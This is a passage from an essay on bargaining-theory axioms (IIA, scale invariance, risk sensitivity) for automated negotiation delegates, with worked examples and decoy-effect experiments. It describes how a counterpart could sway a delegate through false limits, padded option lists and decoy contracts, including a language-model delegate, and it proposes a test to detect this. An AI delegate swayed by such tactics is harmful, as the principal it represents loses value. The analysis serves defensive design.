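The same calculation works for any limit. Let m be the most that the delegate believes side 2 can get. Equal fractions require x₁/100 = x₂/m, so x₁ = 100x₂/m. The two payoffs sum to 100, which gives x₂(100 + m)/m = 100, and therefore

x₂ = 100m/(100 + m).

| Believed limit m | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
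|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | every efficient split ties |
| 80 | (50, 50) | (55.6, 44.4) | (20, 80) |
| 50 | (50, 50) | (66.7, 33.3) | (50, 50) |
| 25 | (75, 25) | (80, 20) | (75, 25) |

Suppose there is really no limit, but side 1 persuades the delegate that side 2 can get at most 80. Nobody would have chosen a split that gave side 2 more than 80, yet under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution the false belief reduces side 2's payoff by 5.6 units. If m is the most side 2 can get, a small error in m changes side 2's payoff by 10,000/(100 + m)² per unit of error. That is 0.25 when m is near 100, 0.44 when m is near 50, and never more than one, so the loss cannot exceed the size of the error.

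The relative utilitarian solution has no such bound and reacts in the opposite direction, as in the supplier's example. It divides side 2's payoff by m, so a smaller m makes each of side 2's units count for more. If the delegate believes that m is 99, a unit adds 1/99 to the total when side 2 gets it and only 1/100 when side 1 does, so the rule gives side 2 all 99 units. Side 2 therefore gains by slightly understating its best payoff, whereas under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution it gains by overstating it.

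### Where the protection stops

IIA stops protecting side 2 once m falls below 50, because the equal split is then no longer on the list and the Nash solution gives side 2 exactly m. Each further unit by which side 1 understates the limit lowers side 2's share by one unit. That share falls faster than under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, but it is still larger (25 rather than 20 when m is 25). To exploit this, side 1 has to deny that a deal both sides are actively considering is possible. The delegate has a better chance of catching that lie than one about a deal nobody wants.

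Padding can do harm even if the imagined deal looks absurd. Suppose the delegate wrongly believes that a deal worth nothing to side 1 and 120 to side 2 is available. The Nash solution would never select that deal, because its product is zero. But a coin toss between it and (100, 0) is worth (50, 60). The product of 3,000 is higher than the equal split's 2,500, so the delegate aims for a lottery that it cannot get.

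A simple way to test whether the imagined deal changes the Nash deal is to divide each side's gain in the imagined deal by its gain in the Nash deal and add the two ratios. The Nash deal changes if and only if the sum is more than 2. Here the sum is 0/50 + 120/50 = 2.4, so it changes. If the sides cannot use lotteries, as in most commercial contracts, the imagined deal matters only if the product of the two sides' gains is at least as high as in the Nash deal.

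If a designer computes the fallback from the list, changing the list can also move the fallback, which IIA holds fixed. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) considers such fallbacks in a setting where the bargainers are the moral theories a person is undecided between. Nothing actually happens when two theories fail to agree, so the fallback has to be defined another way. One candidate is the "anti-utopia point", which gives each side the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient deal. Another is the "random dictator point", the average result of choosing one side at random to pick its favourite deal.

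In the split without a limit, the anti-utopia point is (0, 0), the random dictator point is (50, 50) if both sides have an equal chance, and the Nash deal is (50, 50) with either fallback. If the delegate believes that side 2 can get at most 50, the efficient deals run only from (100, 0) to (50, 50). The anti-utopia point moves to (50, 0) and the random dictator point to (75, 25), and the Nash deal becomes (75, 25) with either one. Side 2 loses 25 units because of the false limit, compared with 16.7 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with a fixed fallback. A delegate could run into this problem when it has to reconcile the wishes of several family members and there is no obvious default if they disagree.

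### Whether lost options should move the compromise

The examples so far have mostly treated the limit as a mistake. If the limit is real, many economists think it should affect the deal. Luce and Raiffa raised objections of this kind in 1957. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) summarises the criticism that IIA requires the same outcome even when losing options changes the bargaining situation dramatically.

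Thomson makes the objection more specific. In an introduction quoted in *Independence and Implementation* (2011), he observes that any analysis of a negotiation has to simplify it, so the issue is how much information to discard. He thinks one can make a convincing case that IIA discards too much. In his example, the negotiators lose all the deals that would have given one side more than the original compromise and the other side less. He asks elsewhere why such a one-sided loss should not move the compromise against the side that suffered it.

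A limit of 50 on side 2's payoff is a loss of this kind. Without the limit, each side could make demands that heavily favoured it, and side 2 could offer to stop asking for 80 if side 1 gave up a similar demand. Once the limit applies, only side 1 has such demands to give up. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, describes the problem in terms of bargaining power, which can shift when the option set shrinks, even though IIA does not let the solution change in response.

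When the limit rises from 50 to 100, side 2's payoff rises from 33.3 to 50 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution but stays at 50 under the Nash solution. A larger option set can even hurt one side under the Nash solution, as in the earlier example of the supplier's relaxed budget.

*Bargaining and Justice* (1985), a philosophical paper, argues against IIA and the Zeuthen model, in which negotiators reach the Nash solution through a series of concessions. In the model's usual version, each side works out what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, as a share of what it would lose if the talks failed. The side with the smaller share concedes. Suppose side 1 proposes (80, 20) and side 2 proposes (40, 60). By accepting, side 1 would lose 40 of its 80 units, or 50%, and side 2 would lose 40 of its 60, or 67%, so side 1 concedes. The side that concedes is always the one whose proposal gives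 the smaller product of the two sides' payoffs, here 1,600 against 2,400, so the process leads towards the Nash solution.

Deals that neither side proposes play no part in this process. IIA describes people reasonably well if they bargain this way, but not if they justify their demands by pointing to the best they could conceivably get. Experiments that add a decoy to a set of options give some evidence of how much human choices depend on options that hardly anyone takes.

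Thomson reports that Nash defended the axiom by arguing that people usually lack information about which deals are truly available, and that a proposed compromise competes only with fairly similar deals. Thomson grants that an analyst should perhaps model this lack of information explicitly, but sees IIA as a way to express the idea while keeping the model simple.

This axiom can be defended on grounds of robustness, because it makes the deal depend less on how someone wrote the negotiation down. Suppose one analyst lists every split of the 100 units, and another leaves out those that give side 2 more than 50 because side 1 would never sign them. The Nash solution is the same for both lists, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are 16.7 units apart, even though the analysts agree about every deal that has a realistic chance.

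A result in Nakada and Nakamura's paper explains this robustness. They use a version of IIA for rules that may select several deals at once, and they allow option sets without lotteries. An efficient and continuous rule satisfies this version exactly when it always picks the best available deals according to one complete ranking of payoff pairs that is the same for every option set. Removing a pair that ranks below the best one therefore doesn't change the choice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution has no such ranking, because it divides each side's payoff by that side's maximum before comparing deals, and the maximum depends on the option set.

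Nakamura concludes that the criticism of IIA loses its force if an arbitrator aims to maximise a measure of social welfare fixed in advance, and that scale invariance then becomes the more doubtful axiom.

For delegates, the case for letting a limit move the compromise is fairly strong when the limit is a public fact that both sides can check, such as a legal ceiling on a fee, but Nash's defence seems more persuasive when the limit is only one side's claim. IIA does not distinguish between these cases, because a true limit and a false one produce the same option set.

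A designer could drop the axiom and have the two sides agree on the list of possible deals through a neutral procedure before they bargain. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, though, each side would gain by raising its own best payoff on the list and lowering the other's, so they would haggle over whether to list deals that neither expects to sign.

### Rules that keep part of the axiom

Recent work has also looked for weaker forms of IIA. For rules that may select several deals at once, the axiom has two halves. The contraction half requires a selected deal to stay selected when other deals are removed from the list. The expansion half requires that if deals are added and the rule still selects at least one old deal, it must select every old deal that it selected before. Most critics object to the contraction half, but Nakada and Nakamura keep it and weaken the expansion half.

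They give an example in which the expansion half seems too strict. Suppose a rule selects both E, an equal outcome with modest payoffs, and U, an unequal outcome with a high total, because neither is clearly better. Then a new outcome, E′, becomes available. It is better than E for everyone, but not clearly better or worse than U. It would be natural to select U and E′ and drop E. The expansion half forbids this, because a rule that still selects U must also keep E.

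Nakada and Nakamura replace it with two milder conditions. If a rule selects a deal from each of two lists, it must also select that deal from the combined list. If a list grows but the rule selects none of the added deals, the rule must still select every deal it selected before. These conditions, together with the contraction half, efficiency, scale invariance and continuity, characterise what Nakada and Nakamura call the coarse Nash solutions.

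A coarse Nash solution selects every deal that no other available deal clearly beats. In one version, a deal clearly beats another only if it has the higher weighted Nash product for every bargaining weight in some range. This suits an arbitrator who has only a rough idea of the sides' relative power. If the sides are splitting 100 and the weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, the solution selects every division that gives side 1 between 40 and 60. At one extreme, a coarse Nash solution selects every deal that no alternative improves for both sides.

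If the delegate believes that side 2 can get at most 50, the divisions that give side 1 less than 50 drop out, and those that give it 50 to 60 remain. But the delegate can sign only one contract. If it picks the middle of the range, the false limit moves its deal from (50, 50) to (55, 45). If it picks the deal with the highest ordinary Nash product, it stays at (50, 50). Nakada and Nakamura prove that the deal with the highest ordinary Nash product is always among those selected when the coarse solution treats the two sides alike. A coarse solution therefore protects against a false limit only if the method for choosing among the selected deals also does.

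Weak IIA restricts the axiom to changes that leave the ideal point where it was. If someone removes unchosen deals but each side's best payoff stays the same, the selection must not change. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions all satisfy this condition. It ensures that the selection stays the same when the delegate overlooks unchosen deals that don't affect either side's best payoff, but it doesn't apply when the delegate is wrong about either side's best deal.

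Peitler uses weak IIA to characterise the relative utilitarian solution, and the proof shows why the ideal point matters so much. Peitler first rescales payoffs so that each side's best is 1. Consider a symmetric list whose only efficient deals are (1, x) and (x, 1), for some x between 0 and 1. Efficiency and symmetry require the rule to select both. The "no benefit of randomization" axiom requires the rule to keep selecting them when lotteries become available, and a convexity axiom requires it to also select every lottery between them. The selected deals are now all those whose payoffs sum to 1 + x, the largest sum available.

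For any other option set with the ideal point (1, 1), we can choose x so that 1 + x equals the largest sum in that set. The set then fits inside the one with the lotteries. Both have the same ideal point, so weak IIA applies and the rule must select exactly the deals that reach the largest sum. Scale invariance extends the result to payoffs on any other scale.

The argument works only because the two sets share an ideal point. Peitler accepts that removing one side's best deal forces a new rescaling, which may change what is best for the group. This is reasonable if the deal is no longer available. But if the delegate merely failed to notice it, the same rescaling can turn a tie among all the efficient splits into a deal of (1, 99). Peitler also shows that dropping scale invariance and restoring IIA in full leads to the utilitarian solution, which maximises the plain sum of payoffs. That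 rule does not use the ideal point, but it depends on the unit in which each side measures its payoff.

Nakamura's results confirm that weak IIA does not close this gap. A rule that satisfies weak IIA, efficiency, scale invariance, continuity and equal treatment of the sides must score each deal by the fraction of its best payoff that each side gets. The Nash solution multiplies the two fractions, so an error in one side's best payoff changes every deal's score by the same factor and the ranking does not change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the smaller of the two fractions, so the same error can change which deal ranks first.

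Nakamura also describes rules that lie between these two. Such a rule scores each deal by the lowest weighted product of the two fractions across a range of bargaining weights, then selects the deal with the highest score. A range that contains only 1/2 gives the Nash solution, and a range from 0 to 1 gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

With a range from 0.4 to 0.6 in the split of 100, the deal at first follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as the believed limit m falls from 100, reaching (60, 40) when m is 66.7. It then stays there until m drops below 40, which rules that deal out. A false limit of 50 thus leaves side 2's share unchanged under the Nash solution, but lowers it by 10 units under this rule and by 16.7 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A designer who wants real limits to affect the deal, but doubts the delegate's information, can narrow the range to reduce how much a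 side can lose from a false limit.

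## Experiments that add a decoy option

To test whether unchosen options influence real choices, experimenters have added an option that hardly anyone will take, called a decoy. The option it may promote is called the target. Most of this research concerns people choosing alone. Suppose someone is torn between a large flat far from the centre and a small flat close to it. Adding a third flat, slightly smaller than the large one and even further out, can make the large flat more popular, which is called the attraction effect. The target, here the large flat, is better than the decoy in both size and location, whereas the small flat is better only in location. If the third flat is instead a huge one in a remote suburb, the large flat becomes the middle option in both size and location, and any resulting rise in its popularity is called a compromise effect.

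In a negotiation, the two sides' payoffs take the place of size and location. An attraction decoy gives both sides lower payoffs than the target does, but it gives one side a higher payoff than that side would get from the other original contract. A compromise decoy makes the target each side's second-best contract of the three.

Both effects violate IIA. Under IIA, a pair that would sign contract B from a list of A, B and C would also sign it from A and B alone, so adding C cannot raise the share of pairs that sign B. If a rule selects A and B as tied, this conclusion assumes that pairs sign each equally often. The attraction effect also violates weak IIA, because a dominated decoy leaves both sides' best payoffs unchanged. A compromise decoy raises one side's best payoff, so weak IIA allows the deal to change.

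### Short lists of contracts

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, had 272 participants negotiate over 22 lists of two or three contracts, with a new partner each time. Each contract specified a number of points for each partner, and both saw all the payoffs. They had 120 seconds to chat freely and click on contracts. A deal became binding once both had clicked on the same contract, and if time ran out, both got nothing. They could not agree on a lottery. Participants earned £1 for every 20 points they made in three rounds, which the computer picked at the end.

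Each list produced 136 negotiations. The table shows the share of all negotiations, including failed ones, in which pairs signed the target with and without the decoy. The p-values come from one-sided tests.

| Original contracts | Target | Decoy | Effect tested | Without decoy | With decoy | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 60), (60, 40) | (60, 40) | (80, 20) | compromise | 46% | 55% | 0.050 |
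| (40, 60), (60, 40) | (60, 40) | (50, 30) | attraction | 46% | 52% | 0.112 |
| (40, 120), (65, 55) | (65, 55) | (120, 40) | compromise | 75% | 87.5% | 0.007 |
| (40, 120), (65, 55) | (65, 55) | (55, 45) | attraction | 75% | 88% | 0.009 |

Each decoy helped the side it favoured, even though pairs almost never signed it. When (120, 40) was added to the list, only 1.5% of pairs signed it, but the share signing (40, 120) fell from 18% to 5%. With failed negotiations counted as zero, side 1's average payoff rose from 55.8 to 60.7 points and side 2's fell from 62.4 to 54.9. Adding (80, 20) to the first list had a smaller effect, raising side 1's average by 3.6 points and lowering side 2's by 2.1.

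Decoys did little to help their targets when one option was an equal split. When pairs chose between (40, 120) and (80, 80), 98% signed the equal split, which also had as large a total as any contract on the list. Neither kind of decoy made (40, 120) more popular. When the equal split was (60, 60), which had a smaller total than (40, 120), 92% still signed it, and again no decoy significantly helped its target. One decoy may have backfired. Adding (5, 155) made (40, 120) the middle option but barely changed how often pairs signed it, and failed negotiations rose from 0.7% to 5%.

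Replacing the equal contract (60, 60) with the slightly unequal (65, 55) cut agreement on that contract from 92% to 75%, which left room for a decoy to increase it. The decoy (55, 45) increased agreement on (65, 55), but the equal decoy (50, 50) did not, and 14% of pairs signed (50, 50) although both sides would have earned more from (65, 55).

Galeotti and colleagues pooled the lists designed to test each effect and found a significant compromise effect (p = 0.014) and a weaker attraction effect (p = 0.067). Three of the comparisons in the table account for most of these results, and one of the three is barely significant at the 5% level, so the experiment on its own would be modest evidence.

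Galeotti and colleagues found much stronger evidence in a second experiment, which ran 16 more sessions with new participants. They repeated some lists and added others, testing most of them with about 128 pairs. Adding (80, 20) to the mirror-image contracts raised agreement on (60, 40) from 46% to 54%. Agreement on (65, 55) rose from 72% to 81% with the compromise decoy (120, 40), and to 89% with the attraction decoy (55, 45). The pooled tests gave p = 0.004 for compromise and p < 0.001 for attraction.

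The new lists also showed where the effects are stronger or weaker:

- An equal split can benefit from a decoy if it pays little enough. With (50, 50) in place of (60, 60), a compromise decoy raised agreement on the equal split from 69% to 77% (p = 0.013).
- Severe conflict weakens the compromise effect. When the original contracts were (50, 150) and (150, 50), adding (170, 30) raised agreement on (150, 50) only from 43% to 46%, which was not significant.
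- Extreme decoys work about as well as moderate ones. Adding (155, 5) to (40, 120) and (65, 55) raised agreement on (65, 55) from 72% to 87%, although no pair signed the decoy.

Galeotti and colleagues had expected people to ignore a contract as lopsided as (155, 5), but it still affected what they signed. This result bears on Nash's defense of IIA, in which he argued that a compromise competes only with fairly similar deals.

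Decoys also shortened the negotiations. In the first experiment, pairs that reached a deal did so about 13% faster with a compromise decoy and 9% faster with an attraction decoy. One explanation is that a decoy gives negotiators a reason to pick one contract when they have no other way to decide.

### What the bargaining rules predict

The participants could not use lotteries, so some of the rules need adapting. For the Nash solution, Galeotti and colleagues still choose the contract with the largest product of payoffs. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they calculate each side's payoff as a fraction of the best payoff that side could get, then choose the contract whose smaller fraction is largest. The egalitarian solution can be adapted in a similar way, by choosing the contract whose smaller payoff is largest. The relative utilitarian solution stays the same.

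The contracts (40, 60) and (60, 40) both have a Nash product of 2,400. The decoy (80, 20) has a product of 1,600, so adding it leaves them tied. In the other list, (40, 120) has a product of 4,800 and (65, 55) has a product of 3,575. Adding (120, 40), which also has a product of 4,800, creates a tie between the two most unequal contracts. The Nash solution does not move to the target in either list.

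Adding the decoy moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to the target in both cases. Before (80, 20) joins the first list, each side's best payoff is 60, and the smaller of the two sides' fractions of their best payoffs is 40/60 for both contracts. The decoy raises side 1's best payoff to 80, which lowers the smaller fraction to 40/80 for (40, 60) but leaves it at 40/60 for (60, 40), so the solution selects (60, 40). In the second list, the best payoffs are initially 65 and 120, and the smaller fraction is 0.62 for (40, 120) and 0.46 for (65, 55). Adding (120, 40) raises side 1's best payoff to 120, which lowers the smaller fraction to 0.33 for (40, 120) but leaves it at 0.46 for (65, 55), so the solution selects (65, 55).

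| Rule | (40, 60), (60, 40) | With (80, 20) added | (40, 120), (65, 55) | With (120, 40) added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | tie | same tie | (40, 120) | (40, 120) and (120, 40) tie |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | tie | (60, 40) | (40, 120) | (65, 55) |
| Egalitarian | tie | same tie | (65, 55) | (65, 55) |
| Relative utilitarian | tie | (40, 60) | (40, 120) | (40, 120) and (120, 40) tie |
| Fallback bargaining | tie | (60, 40) | tie | (65, 55) |
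| Most common agreement | tie | (60, 40), 55% | (65, 55), 75% | (65, 55), 87.5% |

None of the rules fits all the results. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution correctly predicts that both decoys help their targets, but it also predicts that pairs will sign (40, 120) without a decoy, and only 18% did. It also rules out the attraction effect. The egalitarian solution correctly predicts the most common agreement in the second list, but not that a decoy will make it more common. The relative utilitarian solution's prediction moves in the wrong direction in the first list. Most pairs seem to have looked for a roughly equal contract, and the decoy seems to have swayed some that might otherwise have signed something else.

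Participants may have cared about fairness, in which case the points did not measure their utilities. That could explain why the Nash solution so often picks the wrong contract, but not why adding a decoy makes a difference. As Galeotti and colleagues point out, the Nash solution rules out both effects for any preferences under which a contract's value does not depend on what else is on the list.

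### Fallback bargaining

Fallback bargaining, the fifth rule in the table, uses only each side's ranking of the options. Brams and Kilgour describe the procedure in *Fallback Bargaining*. Both sides start with their first choice, then both add their second, and so on until they have an option in common. The name refers to falling back on less preferred options, not to the payoffs if talks fail.

Fallback bargaining gives a tie when there are only two contracts and the sides rank them in opposite ways. When (80, 20) is added to (40, 60) and (60, 40), side 1 ranks the three contracts (80, 20), (60, 40), (40, 60), and side 2 ranks them in reverse. Their first choices differ, but (60, 40) is in the top two for both, so it is selected. Adding the attraction decoy (50, 30) instead leads to the same result, because side 1 ranks it between (60, 40) and (40, 60) and side 2 ranks it last. Fallback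 bargaining thus predicts both effects whatever the payoffs, provided that the sides disagree about the two original contracts.

de Clippel and Eliaz (2009), in *Reason-Based Choice*, show that these effects come close to defining the rule. Their version of the attraction effect says that when a new option is worse for both sides than some selected option, the rule should keep only the selected options that are better than the new one for both sides. Their version of the compromise effect says that a rule should not select two options if a third lies between them in both rankings. They add efficiency, symmetry and a mild form of consistency, under which removing an option that is not the only one selected must leave at least one of the selected options in place. With some basic conditions on how the rule uses the rankings, only fallback bargaining satisfies all of these. For a rule that always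 selects exactly one option, the consistency condition is the same as IIA. Fallback bargaining can satisfy it and still show both effects because it sometimes selects two.

The experiments show that fallback bargaining is not a general description of how people negotiate. The rule uses only each party's ranking of the contracts, which doesn't show whether a contract is equal. It therefore treats (60, 60) and (65, 55) alike when the alternative is (40, 120), but the participants treated them differently.

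The rule suits delegates because it needs no utility scale, so errors in the units or curvature of utility do no harm as long as the rankings are right. But the result depends on how many options of each kind are on the list. Suppose the options are (80, 20), (50, 50) and (20, 80). Both sides have (50, 50) in their top two, so the rule selects it. Then side 1 adds (79, 19) and (78, 18), two slightly worse copies of its favourite. Its top three are now (80, 20) and the two copies, while side 2's are (20, 80), (50, 50) and (80, 20). Only (80, 20) is in both, so the rule selects it and side 1 gains 30 units. The copies would not change the outcome under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian or relative utilitarian solutions, at least if the last two break any ties in the same way each time.

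### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

In free-form talks it is hard to tell whether a decoy changes what people propose or what they accept. Maus (2024), in *Essays on Social Reference Points and the Compromise Effect in Bargaining*, reports an experiment conducted with Montero and Sefton that measures the two effects separately. In an ultimatum game, one person proposes a division of money and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. The 110 participants divided £20 and played both roles. The proposer could offer a greedy split, £16 for the proposer and £4 for the responder, or a fairer one, either £12 and £8 or £10 each. In some games the options also included a decoy, an even greedier split of £18 and £2. Responders stated in advance which offers they would accept.

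The decoy produced no compromise effect in the final deals. When the fairer split was £12 and £8, the share of pairs that ended up with the greedy split of £16 and £4 was 11% without the decoy and 9% with it. Some proposers offered the decoy itself, which 70% of responders rejected. But individual behaviour did change. The decoy reduced rejections of the greedy split from 57% to 48%. Nine proposers offered the fairer split without the decoy and the greedy one with it, while one did the reverse. When the fairer split was equal, neither change was significant, which matches the weak decoy effects that Galeotti and colleagues found when an equal contract was available.

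A responder might accept the greedy split because the proposer could have been greedier. To test this, Maus also had the computer choose the offer at random, so that responders could not reward or punish anyone's intentions. The decoy still reduced rejections from 40% to 36% (p = 0.035), so gratitude for the proposer's restraint cannot be the whole explanation.

The change among proposers is harder to explain. When responders had no right to refuse, proposers did not switch significantly more often towards the greedy split than away from it. Maus takes this as a sign that proposers in the ultimatum game at least partly anticipated responders' reactions. But proposers' stated estimates of the chance that responders would accept the greedy split barely rose, from 32% without the decoy to 33% with it.

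### When the other side can add options

Unlike a false limit on one side's payoff, a decoy need not involve a lie. A counterpart that adds (155, 5) to the list would sign that deal, so checking whether the option is available will not remove it. Ruling out deals below the principal's fallback will not remove it either, because the principal's payoff of 5 is above the fallback of 0.

The delegate's rule can protect against decoys instead. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, adding (155, 5) to (40, 120) and (65, 55) moves the deal from (40, 120) to (65, 55), so side 2 loses 65 points. The Nash and egalitarian solutions do not change, although lotteries can let an extreme option affect the Nash solution, as in the earlier padding example. This is a strong argument for IIA when a delegate's counterpart can add options at will.

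A delegate built on a language model may judge which proposal seems reasonable instead of applying a formal rule, so a decoy could influence it in ways that the formal rules exclude. Experiments on product choices by AI shoppers test for this effect. One safeguard is to have the delegate choose twice, once from the full list and once without the options that the counterpart added. If the choice switches from one original option to another, the added options influenced the delegate even though it chose none of them.

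Decoys can also affect the principal, for example when a delegate asks her to choose among three possible deals. *Panacea or Pandora's Box?*, an article on the costs of options in negotiation, argues that people tend to make worse decisions when they have several options. Galeotti and colleagues describe a similar risk in hiring, where a manager could shortlist a candidate who is slightly worse than the manager's favourite in every respect. They mention a common guideline that interviewers should assess candidates against the job criteria, not against each other. A delegate could likewise show its principal how well each deal matches what she said she wanted before showing her the deals side by side.

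The size of these effects in real negotiations is uncertain. The participants knew both sides' exact monetary payoffs and chose from at most three contracts, whereas a delegate usually knows less about the payoffs and has more contracts to choose from. Galeotti and colleagues suggest that private payoffs could strengthen decoy effects by making equal splits harder to recognise, but could also weaken them because the sides might not know which contract is the compromise. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *Can the decoy effect increase cooperation in networks?* (Cerrone, Feri and colleagues, 2025) found that a dominated option made people more likely to choose the target, though the effect was weaker in networks than when people decided alone. But Rath's *Asymmetric Dominance of Perceptual Decoy* cites a 2021 study by Trendl and colleagues that found no attraction effect when people chose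 between films. Rath suggests that such failures may occur because the decoy was not clearly worse than the target and only the target.

The experiments also cannot show whether a delegate should satisfy IIA, because they measure what people do, and a principal may well want a delegate that is less suggestible than she is. They are more directly relevant when the delegate has to predict a human counterpart. In the first experiment, a delegate that assumed people ignore unchosen options would have underestimated agreement on the target by 9 and 12.5 percentage points in the two lists with the strongest compromise effects. All of these experiments add options, but another uses a tax to remove unchosen ones.

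## Scale invariance: the arbitrary units of preference

Participants in the decoy experiments saw each contract as a number of points, each worth the same amount of money to both partners. A delegate rarely has such a common unit, because it infers its principal's utilities from her choices and answers. These show how she compares deals, but not how her satisfaction compares with anyone else's.

Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so two job-seekers who answered the delegate's questions alike would get identical scores, even if one badly wanted a particular contract and the other barely cared which she got. Asking for marks out of ten doesn't solve the problem, since two people who want a contract equally may give it different marks.

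Nash sets the zero point of each side's utility scale at the outcome without a deal but leaves the unit open. *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) calls the choice of unit completely arbitrary and proposes testing whether a bargaining rule still selects the same deal when the size of one side's unit changes.

### Changing one side's unit

Suppose two sides split 100 units of a good, each side's utility is the number of units it gets, and both get nothing if they disagree. The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give each side 50 units. Now suppose the delegate halves side 2's reported value per unit, so that side 2's s units count as s/2. The egalitarian solution then requires 100 − s = s/2, which raises side 2's share from 50 to 66.7 units.

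The other two solutions stay at 50, as they did in the earlier tariff example, and every efficient split still ties under the relative utilitarian solution.

If the delegate multiplies side 2's payoffs by k, the egalitarian solution gives side 2 a share of 100/(1 + k). When the correct k is 1, using 0.9 raises that share only to 52.6 units, but using 0.1 raises it to 90.9. Neither side's choices can rule out the larger error. A rule that maximises the plain sum of payoffs shifts the split the other way and more sharply, giving side 1 everything as soon as k falls below 1.

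Changing the zero point of a payoff scale does not affect the outcome under any of these bargaining solutions, because they all use gains over the fallback. But the delegate must shift the fallback by the same amount as the other payoffs.

### Rescaling scores to run from 0 to 1

Software negotiators often put both sides' scores on a scale from 0 to 1. *Normalization*, part of the documentation for the automated negotiation library NegMAS, does this by subtracting the lowest score on the list of outcomes and dividing by the difference between the highest and the lowest. If the scores run from 10 to 19 and the fallback is 15, the rescaled fallback is 5/9. A mistake in the list changes the scale. If the delegate's list leaves out every outcome that scores more than 16, the rescaled fallback becomes 5/6.

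Rescaling does not affect the Nash solution, because it multiplies all of a side's gains by the same factor. But it does change some other rules. If each side's fallback is scored zero and its best listed deal one, equalising the rescaled gains gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and maximising their sum gives the relative utilitarian solution. A designer who programs "equal gains" into a system that rescales this way therefore removes the dependence on arbitrary units but makes the deal depend on each side's best listed option. With the earlier false limit of 80 on side 2's payoff, for example, equalising the rescaled gains gives side 2 only 44.4 of the 100 units, whereas equalising the original gains still gives it 50. However, equalising the original gains only makes sense if the two sides' original units are comparable.

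The position of zero matters too. The NegMAS source code lets the user place zero at either the fallback or the lowest score. Suppose side 1 has an outside offer worth 40 units. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions then both give 70 units to side 1 and 30 to side 2. If the delegate places zero at the worst outcome and mistakes that zero for the fallback, both solutions give each side 50, so side 1 gets 20 fewer units. NegMAS avoids this by applying the same formula to the fallback and the scores.

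When NegMAS rescales a whole negotiation, it uses one shared scale by default, to keep the sides' utilities comparable. If one side's scores run from 0 to 10 and the other's from 5 to 15, the shared scale puts them at 0 to 0.67 and 0.33 to 1. This preserves any comparison in the original scores, even a meaningless one. If one side's form used marks out of 10 and the other's used marks out of 100, the first side's gains would look a tenth as large as they should, and an equal-gains rule would give that side 90.9 of 100 units.

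Rescaling can also distort one person's own preferences. Suppose a job-seeker is considering salaries from €3,000 to €4,000 a month and up to four days a week at home. She says the two issues matter equally, so €1,000 is worth four days, or €250 a day. The employer then rules out salaries above €3,500. Rescaling the salary scores to the shorter range doubles the score of each euro, so the delegate must reduce the weight of salary from 1/2 to 1/3 to compensate. NegMAS's method makes this adjustment automatically. A delegate that kept the equal weights would value a day at home at only €125 and so rank some contracts wrongly, which scale invariance does not prevent.

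### Mistakes about risk

Scale invariance also doesn't cover mistakes about the curvature of a utility function, as in the earlier example of a risk-averse person who gets €33.33 of €100 under the Nash solution. Let s be side 1's fraction of the money. Side 1's utility is √s and side 2's is 1 − s. The Nash product √s × (1 − s) is largest when 1 − s = 2s, so side 1 gets a third. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires √s = 1 − s, which gives side 1 38.2%. Kıbrıs reports the same two results for a tariff negotiation. The relative utilitarian solution maximises √s + 1 − s, which gives side 1 25%.

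The egalitarian solution also gives 38.2% to side 1 if the delegate measures shares as fractions. If the delegate measures them in euros, the condition becomes √x = 100 − x and side 1 gets €90.49, even though the two people and their preferences are the same.

The delegate can estimate the curvature by asking questions about gambles, but the answers may be inaccurate. Someone with square-root utility would find a coin toss between €100 and nothing as good as €25 for certain. If she answers €30 by mistake and the delegate fits a curve of the form sʳ to her answer, it would estimate r at 0.58 instead of 0.5. Her share would rise from 33.3% to 36.5% under the Nash solution, and from 38.2% to 40.5% under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

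Risk aversion lowers a side's share because it weakens that side's threats. Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution and Its Extension*, restate Nash's theory in terms of physical agreements and preferences instead of utility numbers. The Nash deal can be described in a similar way, by the risk of breakdown each side would accept. Suppose the offer is an equal split of €100 and side 2 demands €60. If side 2 has linear utility, it gains by holding out as long as the risk of ending with nothing is below 16.7%. Side 1, with square-root utility, would insist on €50 rather than accept €40 only if that risk is below 10.6%. Side 2 can therefore make a threat that side 1 is unwilling to resist, which neither side can do at the Nash deal.

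The axiom of risk sensitivity generalises this pattern by requiring that when one side becomes more risk-averse, the other side's payoff does not fall. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both satisfy it. Under these solutions, a delegate that overestimates its principal's risk aversion can therefore make the deal worse for her but not better. For the same reason, the other side has an incentive to appear less risk-averse than it is.

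Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler also proved that any efficient, risk-sensitive rule must be scale-invariant. The formal risk-sensitivity axiom covers every increasing transformation of a side's utility that is concave, meaning that it never curves upwards. This includes changing the unit and changing it back, because neither has any curvature. Neither change may lower the other side's payoff, so that payoff must stay the same, and efficiency then determines the rest of the deal.

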